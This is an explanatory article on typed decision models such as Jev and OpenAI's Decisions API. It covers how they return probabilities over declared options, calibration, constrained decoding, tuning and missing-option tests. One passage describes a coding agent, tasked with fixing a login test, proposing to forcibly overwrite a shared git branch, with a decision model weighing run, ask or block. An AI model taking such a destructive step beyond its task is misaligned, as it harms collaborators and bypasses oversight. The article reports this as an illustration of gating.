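# Typed decision models and large language models as decision-makers in agent workflows: determinism, reliability and human review

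## Decisions inside an agent workflow

An agent workflow is a computer program that gives part of its work to a language model and uses the model's output to determine what happens next. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. By itself, it can produce only text. The code around it, often called the harness, gathers the material for the model, runs tools such as a database search or a payment, passes the results back and stops when the job is finished.

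Much of a harness consists of decision points, places where the program needs one answer from a set known in advance. For example, it may have to send a ticket to one of four teams, or choose whether to run a shell command proposed by an agent, block it or ask somebody. Everyday examples in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) include whether an email is spam, which of five tools an agent should use, how urgent a ticket is from 1 to 5, and whether a generated reply is safe to show. Each decision is small, but a single workflow can contain hundreds of them, according to Microsoft (2026), and delays add up when one step waits for another. In an example from *Microsoft-Decision-1* (Jaloza, 2026), adding 100 milliseconds to each of twenty consecutive decisions makes the user wait two extra seconds.

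Until recently, developers mostly asked a large language model these questions as text, or trained a small model for each question. Since September 2026 they have also been able to buy a typed decision model. It takes a question and its permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of prose.

### A ticket that may be a refund request

Microsoft illustrates routing with the customer message "I was charged twice for my subscription." The program has to choose between billing, technical support and account management before anyone replies. It is harder to decide whether the customer is asking for a refund, because the message never mentions one, although most people who have paid twice would like one.

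A classifier is a model that sorts an input into one of several categories, here "wants a refund" and "does not". Most classifiers produce a probability distribution, which gives each category a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The developer then picks a threshold. If the probability of the answer is above the threshold, the program acts on it; otherwise, it does something else.

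Allie Laabs of TypeSafe, the company that makes the typed decision model Jev, divides the refund job between model and code. In Laabs's example, which AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) summarises, Jev estimates how likely it is that the customer wants money back. Ordinary code then works out whether the customer is eligible and keeps the payment within the company's limit. With invented numbers, the steps might run like this:

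1. The model receives the ticket and returns a probability of 0.93 that the customer wants a refund.
2. The code compares 0.93 with a threshold of 0.90 and goes on.
3. The code looks up the account, finds two charges for the same month, and confirms that both fall within the refund period.
4. The code compares the amount with a limit of $100. Below the limit it pays, and above it a member of staff decides.

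The split uses the model's judgement where no exact rule exists. People ask for refunds in countless ways, some so indirect that a colleague might miss them. Checking the limit only means comparing two numbers, so code should do it. The split also limits the harm from the model's mistakes. If the model mistakes a message for a refund request, the company at worst pays a small refund that its own rules allowed. If the model misses a request, an annoyed customer writes again. However, the code cannot fix a meaningless score of 0.93, and much of the dispute about typed decision models is about that number.

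### Choice, Score and Noul

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev defines three types of question, and the other vendors have largely copied them. All three are about a state, the text or structured data that the program sends with the question, such as the ticket and perhaps the customer's plan and payment history.

A Choice question asks for one option from a list, such as the team that should handle the ticket. Jev accepts up to 255 options.

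A Score question places the state on an ordered scale of two to ten levels. The score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a lukewarm restaurant review scored on a scale from 0 (negative) to 3 (glowing). Jev gave level 1 a probability of 0.69 and level 2 a probability of 0.31, so the score is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31.

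A Noul question is a yes/no question whose answer is the probability of yes. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, reports that the name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution of a single yes-or-no event. OpenAI calls this type of question a predicate, and Microsoft calls it Yes/No.

A program can send many questions about one state in a single request. Jev evaluates each question without access to the other answers, and the developer combines the answers in code. Choice and Score answers also include a separate confidence value, which summarises how concentrated the probabilities are. Version 1.14 of Jev added a fourth type, Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around something in an image. TypeSafe recommends Box only for prototypes.

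Jevals recorded a real request on 21 September 2026 with version 1.13.0. The ticket came from a customer whose third payout of the week had bounced and who had two contractors to pay by Friday. Jev gave 0.97 to the billing team, 0.89 to the need for a reply today, and 0.07 to a refund request. The last figure looks right because the customer wants money to go out and hasn't been overcharged.

In a second recording, a coding agent assigned to fix a failing login test proposed running a git command that forcibly overwrites the shared copy of a branch. The options were to run the command, ask a person or block it. Jev gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49, leaving almost nothing for running the command. A program that used only the top option would treat this as a clear instruction to ask, but a developer might reasonably handle a near tie between asking and blocking differently.

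### From trained classifiers to Jev

Programs made judgements of this sort long before agents existed. To train a classifier, people label examples of one task, such as several thousand old tickets, and fit a model to them. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but its labels are fixed. If the company opens a fifth support team, someone has to label new tickets and retrain the classifier.

Large language models removed that step. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces the change through GPT-3, the OpenAI model that popularised scoring possible answers by their likelihood without training for the particular task. A developer could now describe the categories in a prompt, the written instruction to the model, and change them the same day. But the answer was still text. A model might write "Billing", "the billing team", or a whole paragraph containing the answer, and the code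 had to extract it. Constrained decoding solved much of this problem by blocking every token that would break a schema, a formal description of the permitted output, so the model can write only output the program can read.

TypeSafe, founded in 2024 by Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng, released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. Almeida had earlier worked at OpenAI on the methods used to teach language models to follow instructions. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison prefers the plainer name "decision model", which several vendors have adopted.

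The term "typed decision model" comes from Tang and Zheng, who define it by three properties. First, the caller declares the options at request time, and the output covers exactly those options. Second, the model can answer several isolated questions about one state together. Third, the output is the probability distribution itself, which code is meant to threshold, rank or route on. By their account, likelihood scoring, guaranteed valid output and small models that accept fresh labels at request time all existed before Jev, and the novelty lies mostly in combining them. Their review, which they call an early map, covers 28 papers that researchers posted between 19 and 24 September. The number of papers in so short a period suggests excitement, but also that researchers had little time for careful work.

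Competitors appeared within weeks. Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper* describes a family of models with the same interface as Jev, so customers can switch by changing an address and a model name. Cloudflare publishes the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone may run them on their own machines. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nikunj Handa, who leads OpenAI's API products, said the team saw Jev and then adjusted how the existing model GPT-6 Luna runs, without training a new one. Microsoft further trained other developers' open-weight models.

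| Product | Released in 2026 | Underlying model | List price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe) | 15 September, early access | Undisclosed | $0.042 |
| Clef and Clef-flash (Cloudflare) | 1 October | 27 and 9 billion parameters, open weights | $0.240 and $0.038 |
| Clef-omni (Cloudflare) | After Clef | 30 billion parameters, open weights; also takes audio and video | $0.150 |
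| Decisions API (OpenAI) | 6 October, beta; 22 October, general | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 9 October | Qwen3.5-9B | – |
| Microsoft-Decision-1.1 | 18 November | Gemma 4 26B | $0.042 |

The OpenAI price comes from *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), published on the day of the beta. None of the vendors with a price in the table charges for output.

Volunteers and small firms moved even faster. Kev, a recreation of Jev built on the open-weight model Qwen 3.5, existed within a week, and Tang and Zheng counted at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface before the end of September. By 23 October, some five weeks after the first product, the research firm AIMultiple had a ranking, the System One Index, which placed the newest Jev seventh and OpenAI's Decisions API fourteenth, as 凤凰网 reported. In November, Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions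 in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) brought the three question types to people who build workflows from ready-made steps, without requiring them to deploy a model.

### The case for a bounded model

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) asks why so little work has been automated when language models have been very good at conversation for years. Part of Almeida's answer is that even a model that does a task correctly 95% of the time cannot automate it if the model does not indicate when it is in the other 5%.

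Suppose the refund desk receives 1,000 tickets in a day and the model judges 950 of them correctly. If nothing distinguishes the 50 mistakes from the rest, staff must read all 1,000 tickets to catch them, and the model saves them no work. Suppose a second model is equally accurate but gives low probabilities to 150 tickets, including 45 of the 50 mistakes. Staff read those 150, and the model settles the other 850 alone and gets 5 wrong, an error rate of about 0.6%. Deferral means withholding the automatic answer and passing the case on, and coverage is the share of cases the model keeps, here 85%. Box, a document storage company, uses OpenAI's Decisions API to route insurance certificates and sends the less confident cases to reviewers, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

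The arithmetic works only if the mistakes are concentrated among the low-probability answers. Almeida says this is true of Jev because TypeSafe trains it with Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims to make answers given a probability of 80% correct about 80% of the time. By contrast, Almeida thinks language models tend to be overconfident and inconsistent when asked for their confidence.

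In the launch post, the seller goes much further, claiming that Jev matches existing language models on suitable tasks, is two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient, and "can't hallucinate". Tang and Zheng note that TypeSafe published no results on public benchmarks and instead compared Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev and 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. Jevals timed Jev and six language models on the same short questions and found medians of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev and 0.53 to 2.21 seconds for the others, which makes Jev at most about five times faster. Almeida's figures show a larger advantage, probably because they include long responses, which take a language model far more time than a one-word verdict.

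Some tasks also don't need a model that flags its own errors. Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each open role and passes the best 2,000 to a second model. This first filter can tolerate some mistakes, so Jack & Jill had automated it with a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, before switching to Jev. AI Engineer reports from TypeSafe's own case study that the two models kept almost the same share of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, but Jev cost less.

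### The case for a language model

Language models can return typed answers too, since constrained decoding guarantees the form of the output. TypeSafe itself supplies a Python adapter that sends Choice, Score and Noul questions to other companies' language models so that developers can compare the results. OpenAI's product further weakens the distinction between typed decision models and language models because it runs on a general language model. In the early studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed, a typed interface did not in itself improve accuracy over comparable ways of reading probabilities from a language model.

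A language model can also reason before it answers, by writing out intermediate steps. Suppose the double charge turns out to be two licences, one of which the customer cancelled a day too late under last year's terms but in time under this year's. A careful person would work through the dates on paper. For questions like this, TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask about each factor separately and combine the answers in code, because Jev works best on what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds. This is sound advice, and it lets the developer control how much each factor counts. But the developer has to do the reasoning beforehand for every kind of ticket, including kinds that have not arrived yet.

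A fixed list is weakest on those unforeseen tickets. Suppose the customer adds that the second charge went to a card they have never owned, which sounds like fraud. If the list contains only billing, technical support and account management, the probabilities still have to add up to 1 across those three. Jevals recommends an extra "other" option for this reason. It lets the program detect that something does not fit, but not what. A language model could write one sentence about the unknown card, and whoever picked up the ticket would know where to begin.

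Jev also returns a number without an explanation, which makes its decisions hard to question and hides any bias. A language model can explain its decisions, though Willison concedes that the explanation may be wrong. He hoped nobody would use Jev to rank job applicants. By October, TypeSafe was presenting Jack & Jill as a success.

Developers can use both kinds of model in one workflow. Microsoft suggests a decision model for picking the next step and a generative model for tasks that need reasoning, explanation or writing. At the refund desk, the decision model would classify the customer's request, and a language model would draft the reply and examine the ticket about the unknown card.

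## How each kind of model produces an answer and a probability

A model at a decision point turns the ticket into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a score for each possible output. Different kinds of model have different possible outputs and write different amounts of text before they answer. Both differences affect what a figure such as the 0.93 in the refund example means.

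### A trained encoder

Many trained classifiers use an encoder, such as Google's BERT, which is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of continuing it. The developer attaches an output layer with one row of weights for each label. Multiplying the text's numbers by a row gives that label's score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training on labelled tickets adjusts the weights until the correct labels tend to get the highest scores.

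The encoder never receives the names of the labels. The third row means "account management" only because people labeled tickets about account management with a 3. A new row for a fifth team would contain arbitrary numbers, so adding a team requires retraining.

Some newer encoders do take the options as input. Laya, an open model with at most 0.4 billion parameters, places a marker at each option in the request and scores the markers, according to Tang and Zheng. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Laya trained on one benchmark's training questions. It got 76.2% of the test questions right, while an untuned language model with 27 billion parameters got 72.0%. This advantage did not carry over to eight other human-labelled sources, where Laya got 51.6% and the language model 73.2%.

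### A readout over the options in the request

A language model has an output layer too, but its rows stand for tokens. Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model that many of these studies use, has about 248,000 of them. A readout uses only the few rows that can name an answer:

1. The code writes a prompt with the state, the question and the options. Each option gets a letter, and the prompt asks for the letter only.
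2. The model processes the whole prompt in a single pass and gives every token a score for coming next.
3. The code keeps the scores of the permitted letters and throws the rest away.
4. Softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

If z₁ to zₙ are the scores of the n options, the probability of option k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose the options for the double charge are A (the customer wants a refund), B (the customer wants an explanation) and C (something else), with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

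These numbers are shares among the listed options, because the formula sums over only those options. Raising or lowering all three scores by 5 leaves the shares unchanged. If option A were deleted and the other scores stayed the same, B's share would rise from 0.24 to 0.73, even though the customer still wants the same thing. In practice the scores would change too, because the options are part of the prompt.

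*AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures the "answer mass", which is the total probability of the permitted letters before the code rescales them to sum to 1. The third step discards this figure. It was at least 0.995 for the typical question on every model in the report's main benchmark. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it was 0.000 because the prompt stopped just before a marker that the model's format requires, yet the rescaled answers still looked plausible. A customer who receives only the rescaled probabilities from a hosted service cannot check the answer mass. Even a high answer mass shows only that the model would reply with one of the letters, and the right answer may still be missing from the list.

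Labeling the options with letters avoids a problem with using their names, which can lose probability merely because they are long or contain rare tokens. But there are only 26 letters. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) numbers the options instead and ends the prompt with "Best answer: [". Choosing option 12 then means continuing with "1", "2" and "]". The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from the start of option 12. The code multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each continuation and rescales the products across all options. With this method, an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories with 69.0% accuracy. The method needs one to three short passes after the prompt.

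For long lists, TypeSafe describes a two-stage procedure in which Jev scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. None of the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed had tested this procedure.

### Correcting a readout for letters and positions

Any readout of this kind inherits biases from the language model. Zhang and colleagues found that their models gave more probability to "Yes" than to "No", and to early letters than to late ones, whatever the state contained. An option's position in the list had a separate effect. With 20 options, reversing the list changed about 33% of the answers, averaged over eleven models.

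The tool AnyJev corrects for position by asking the same question repeatedly, moving every option one place along each time until each has appeared in every position. It then averages the logarithms of each option's probabilities. Suppose there are two options, the refund option would lead by 0.2 in score if position had no effect, and being listed first adds 0.5. The refund option then leads by 0.7 when listed first and trails by 0.3 when listed second. The average is 0.2, which removes the effect of position.

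The correction is exact if position adds a fixed amount to the score, which is only roughly true of real models. On the two 20-option tasks, the share of answers that changed when the option order was reversed fell to 14% and 18%, and accuracy rose by 7.2 and 5.9 points. On a benchmark averaging 3.6 options per question, the correction did not measurably change accuracy. The correction requires one pass per option. Stopping once one option was far enough ahead reduced 18 passes to an average of 7.3, and 98.7% of the answers matched those from all 18.

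AnyJev can also estimate how much probability each label receives regardless of the input, and divide the label's probability by that estimate. This helped slightly on the 20-option tasks, but on a larger test of 46,320 decisions it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0% to 65.0%. The method assumes that no label is much more common than the others, so a support desk where nine tickets in ten concern billing should probably leave it off.

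Hiding the options from one another means their order cannot matter, but it also stops the model from comparing them, which it needs to do to choose one. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on an 18-option question, accuracy fell from 63% to 4%, no better than guessing.

### Decoding constrained to a schema

A language model that writes its answer repeats the scoring step for every token. In constrained decoding, the software checks at each step which tokens could still lead to valid output, sets the scores of all others to minus infinity so that their probability becomes zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities. The model then picks one of the remaining tokens.

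The result always fits the schema, but masking one token at a time can change which answer is most probable. Tang and Zheng trace this effect to research from before Jev. For example, suppose the schema permits three answers, "account closure", "account question" and "refund", and each word is one token. As the first word, the model gives "account" a probability of 0.5, "refund" 0.3, and forbidden words the other 0.2. After "account", it gives "closure" 0.16 and "question" 0.04, while most of the remainder goes to "holder", which is also forbidden.

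The whole answer "account closure" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, "account question" has 0.02 and "refund" has 0.30. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, so "refund" is by far the most likely answer. Constrained decoding rescales after the first word, which gives "account" 0.625 and "refund" 0.375. The mask removes "holder" only after the decoder has chosen "account", too late to lower the probability of that first word. The final probabilities are 0.50 for "account closure", 0.125 for "account question" and 0.375 for "refund".

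The problem disappears if every answer is a single token, such as a letter, because masking then produces the same probabilities as a readout at the same point in the same prompt. Li and Wagle compared the two approaches with Qwen3.5-4B by having it write a bracketed number and by scoring the numbers directly. Both approaches got 81.4% on the 231 published questions of JevBench, a benchmark for typed decision models. However, the prompt ended with the opening bracket in both cases. If a model can begin its reply differently, the probabilities of its first token can disagree with the answer it eventually writes.

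Developers often add a confidence field to the schema, and the model fills in a number such as 0.9. Constrained decoding guarantees only that the field contains a number. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, objects to treating this number as a probability. The model wrote "0.9" because those tokens were likely to come next, which does not show that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. The same model might have assigned a probability of 0.6 to the token for its chosen answer.

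A probability read from the scores can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues found that the untuned readout of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, assigned its top option a probability of at least 0.99 on 99.4% of questions, but its accuracy ranged from 62% to 95% depending on the type of task. The readout still reflects the model's actual preference between the options, and a developer can later correct the readout against labelled examples.

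### Reasoning before the answer

When a language model reasons before it answers, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier results. This helps most with calculations that take several steps. A readout, by contrast, must compute the answer from the ticket in one pass.

When a model reasons before answering, it is less obvious which probability belongs to the answer. Li and Wagle's "Thinking Jev" method cuts the reasoning off after a set number of tokens, adds "Best answer: [" and reads the probabilities of the options as before. By that point the text usually contains a conclusion, and the readout consistently matched the option the reasoning had reached. The probability therefore mostly measures how well the answer fits that one piece of reasoning, including any mistake in it.

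Because another run might reason differently, a program can ask the model several times and count the votes. If three of four runs end in "refund", its vote share is 0.75. With four runs, the share can only be a multiple of 0.25, and a wrong answer gets 1.00 if every run makes the same mistake. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) combines the methods by averaging the log-probabilities from before and after the reasoning.

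Reasoning slows down a large language model's decisions. Chen and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B on two Nvidia H100 chips and measured a median of 7.38 seconds per decision with reasoning. A tuned readout of the same model took 0.04 seconds.

### Training a model for readout

*Large Decision Models*, from October 2026, gives one of the most detailed public descriptions of how to turn a language model into a typed decision model. Its basic training penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct option. With the scores from the refund example, the penalty is 0.41 if the customer did want a refund. If the correct option was "something else", which got a probability of 0.09, the penalty is 2.41. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty, and the software shuffles the options each time so that the model cannot rely on their positions.

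Chen and colleagues began with 22,400 examples, mostly from public data sets. A similar training run with 20,000 public examples raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on human-labelled validation questions from 79.3% to 81.8%. The model was also tested on two sets of questions with unfamiliar rules and labels, which matter most for a product whose customers invent their own options. Its accuracy fell by one point on one set and stayed the same on the other.

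The recipe therefore adds 31,700 examples chosen for variety, many of them synthetic. Language models wrote the synthetic ones with varied subjects, decision rules and label meanings, so that the model being trained has to read each rule instead of recognising a familiar task.

It also uses distillation, in which a slow model (the teacher) trains a fast one (the student). The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote 16,040 questions and answered each four times with reasoning. The researchers kept the 10,331 questions on which at least three of the four answers agreed and the majority matched the answer the teacher had set when writing the question. The student is trained to reproduce the vote shares. If three runs chose A, one chose B and none chose C, it should return 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the penalty grows with the distance between its probabilities and those shares. The student never receives the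 teacher's reasoning, and it still answers in a single pass.

Across three base models, the full recipe beat training on the original examples by 1.8 points on new synthetic questions and 1.5 points on human-labelled ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because the comparison models went through their smaller data set almost three times and overtrained. Against a better-chosen comparison, both gains shrink to 0.8 points, and the gain on synthetic questions could be due to chance. Using the vote shares worked about as well as using the majority answer. The teacher's reasoning did help. Replacing the teacher's answers with the student's own single-pass answers lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's score by between 1.2 and 2.4 points, depending on the test.

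The models had much of this ability before any tuning. In a separate comparison of model sizes, the untuned readout of a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 84.3% accuracy on four development sets, which is 97% of the 86.6% it averaged after tuning. A 0.8-billion-parameter model reached only 76% of its tuned accuracy without tuning. The share also depends on the test. On the new synthetic questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 68.3% untuned and 78.2% with the full recipe, so it reached 87% of its tuned accuracy without tuning.

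Tuning has to change weights deep inside the model to help. When Chen and colleagues adjusted only the output rows for the letters in a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one group of unfamiliar tasks rose by 0.1 points. LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices throughout the model, raised it by 5.6 points with the same data.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training can also make the probabilities more accurate if the penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of yes and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

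Suppose 70 of every 100 customers who write a certain kind of message want a refund, and nothing in the message shows which ones. The model can state any probability it likes:

| Stated probability of "refund" | Expected Brier penalty | Expected cross-entropy penalty | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.233 | 0.658 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 70% |

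If the model states p, the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which simplifies to (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest when p is 0.7, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty. If the model were rewarded only for right answers, the expected reward would be the same for all three rows, because "refund" is the top answer in each.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that the usual way of training reasoning models often makes their calibration worse, because rewards that check only whether an answer is correct do not penalise guessing. In the paper's method, RLCR, a model reasons, then writes an answer and a numerical confidence, and is rewarded for both correctness and calibration. So even a written confidence can be informative if the model is trained to match it to how often its answers are correct.

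A proper scoring rule encourages accurate probabilities only on the questions used in training. Chen and colleagues' overtrained 9-billion-parameter model was trained with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, yet the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. A model that has nearly memorised its training answers can correctly give them a probability of 0.99, then give wrong answers on other tasks the same probability.

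It is unclear how closely Jev's training resembles any of this. TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and has stated its aim. Almeida also mentions a new architecture and a "parallel sampler" that produces all answers in one query. TypeSafe has not published the architecture, the training data or the reward, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward is a proper scoring rule.

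Outsiders have made informed guesses about the undisclosed details. Hume sent Jev 10,000 requests and inferred that it is a pretrained language model with a readout. *What Is RLCD?* (Zhang, 2026) suggests that RLCD extends reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, to longer lists of options and calibrated probabilities. In November, *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still had "Not disclosed" for whether Jev 1.14 and OpenAI's Decisions API reason before answering.

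Some open models were trained without reinforcement learning, so it is not necessary. Tang and Zheng found two that combine cross-entropy with a Brier penalty, and Geuter and colleagues used cross-entropy alone.

### Is every language model already a decision model?

Li and Wagle argue that language models can already do this work, and that developers should tune them only for a specific reason. Their unmodified Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.4% on JevBench, slightly above the 79.7% of reflex 4B, which its developer had tuned from the same model. The difference is four questions, so the result is better read as a tie. Zhang and colleagues likewise attribute the ability to decide to the base model, and say that AnyJev only reads it out better. But their eight untuned models scored from 55% to 80% on most of the same benchmark, so although any language model can return a distribution over options, some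 of those distributions are poor.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a more demanding comparison, in which Jev and an untuned Qwen3.8-27B received identical requests. Jev scored higher on 27 of 37 data sets and lower on 9. Eleven of Jev's leads were larger than the statistical uncertainty, but none of Qwen's were. Many of the differences were tiny, such as 0.933 against 0.932 on film reviews. One of the largest was on a test of contract clauses, where Qwen never gave "void" a probability above 0.5 and so never flagged a void clause. A lower threshold might have caught some of them. Jev's size and training are secret, so its lead does not show how much special training contributes.

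Geuter and colleagues compared the same model before and after tuning. They scored models out of 100 for accuracy and calibration together, on 2,352 questions of their own. Without tuning, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 after a simple correction for overconfidence, and Jev scored 80.1. Tuning with LoRA on about 262,000 questions raised Gemma's score to 89.0. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, because the program that generated 599 of the test questions also generated 28,442 of the training questions. But familiarity alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point gain, and three other models improved by 8 to 16 points.

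Small models and narrow tasks benefit most from tuning. On the 77 categories of bank questions, Li and Wagle's tuning raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's score from 22% to 60%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 69% to 75%. Narrow training data can also make a model worse. When Li and Wagle trained the larger model only on recognising customers' intentions, it began to answer "yes" too often, and its JevBench score fell from 81.4% to 74.9%. A company that tunes a model on its own tickets should therefore set aside some quite different questions for testing.

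Tuning can also make a model write worse, which matters if the same model will draft the reply to the customer. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model added stray text after its answer on 69 of the 231 JevBench questions, although its accuracy had barely changed. Li and Wagle prevented this by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, except in the choice between options. With that penalty and LoRA, the model produced no stray text and answered 84.0% of the JevBench questions correctly, six more questions than before tuning.

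## What a fixed set of answers guarantees

An answer is type-valid if it is one of the options the developer declared in the request. If the options are billing, technical support and account management, "billing" is a type-valid answer to any ticket, including one about a forgotten password. Sun, Shi and colleagues point out in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) that discarding the scores of everything except the declared options makes every answer type-valid, whatever the input or the model's weights. Even a model with random weights would have a type-error rate of 0%, so the rate does not measure how good the decisions are.

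A type-valid answer can still be wrong. The model may have misread the ticket, or the people who labelled the test cases may have followed a rule that wasn't in the request.

Whether the resulting action is safe also depends on the code. At the refund desk, the code enforces a limit, so a wrong "yes" costs little. But even a correct "yes" could do harm if the code then paid the wrong account. When the coding agent tried to overwrite a shared branch, "run the command" and "block it" were both type-valid answers.

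### Can Jev hallucinate?

The launch claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" seems to rest on this argument:

1. Jev's output is always one of the declared options.
2. A hallucination is content that the model invents.
3. The developer wrote the options, so Jev invents nothing by returning one.
4. Therefore Jev can't hallucinate.

The first premise holds by design, and Sun and colleagues found no type errors in any of their tests. The second is weak because people also use "hallucination" for false statements that contain nothing invented. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. Some of the filings cite cases that do not exist, but in 933 of the matters someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A model that picks from a list of real cases can't make up a case, but it can easily pick the wrong one.

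So the claim is true only if "hallucination" means made-up output and excludes confident false answers about the input. Jev can't invent a fourth support team or a refund policy, but it can give a 0.93 probability that a customer wants a refund when the customer only wants an explanation. The code will act on that number just as it would on a false sentence from a language model.

The narrower guarantee is still useful, because the program never receives a reply it can't read. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) compared Jev and Laya with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that had to write an option's name with no constraint on its output. In the main tests, 1,369 of Qwen's replies did not match the required form, while Jev and Laya had no such failures.

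Language models share this guarantee when constrained decoding restricts their output to a schema, and Almeida concedes in the launch post that they can output type-safe values. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) reports a test of 2,823 medical questions on Jev and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which answered under a schema, once with reasoning and once without. All 8,469 replies were valid at the first attempt. A hosted model can still fail to answer. In Demir's tests, one provider's content filter blocked a passage from a criminal case.

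### When the right option is missing

To test whether a model notices a missing option, researchers take questions with known answers, remove the right option from some of them, and add "none of these" to the list. They need to measure both how often the model picks "none" when the right option is missing and how often it does so when the right option is there, because a model that always answered "none" would score perfectly on the first measure.

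Demir did this with the 5,314 test passages of CaseHOLD, a larger data set drawn from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick the holding (what the cited court decided) from five candidates. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made a sixth option, "none of the listed holdings", correct.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Picked "none" when the right holding was there | Overall accuracy |
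|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna through the Decisions API | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna writing its answer | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |

The first four rows are decision models and the last three are language models. Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it rejected about 955 correct holdings, compared with about 66 for pplx-decider. Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check by a lawyer. The results for the two types of model overlap a good deal. Gemini did better than three of the four decision models on both figures, except that pplx-decider had a lower rate of false "none" answers. The language models ran with little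 or no reasoning, so the table does not show their best performance.

Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same one. On the items set aside for this test, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Jev was less cautious on an easier task. The benchmark that compared it with Laya and Qwen used requests sorted into 150 intentions, with five options per question. When the researchers removed the right intention, Jev 1.13 picked "none" 63.7% of the time. When the right intention was available, it wrongly picked "none" for only 3.3% of requests. The corresponding rates were 86.0% and 27.7% for Laya, and 45.0% and 3.7% for Qwen.

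Programs with many possible answers often use a search step to shortlist a few, and the length of the shortlist involves a trade-off. When it grew from two intentions to ten, it contained the right one for 295 of 300 requests instead of 269. But on 100 other requests that fitted none of the 150 intentions, Jev's detection rate fell from 84% to 75% and Qwen's from 85% to 63%, presumably because a longer list contains more options that almost fit. Laya's detection rate rose to 99%, but with ten options it also rejected almost half of the requests that had a right answer on the list.

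An ordinary accuracy test would not show these differences. On another task with 13 categories, when the right category was available, Jev picked it 97.4% of the time and Qwen 96.9%. When it was missing, Jev detected this in 82.4% of cases and Qwen in 25.0%.

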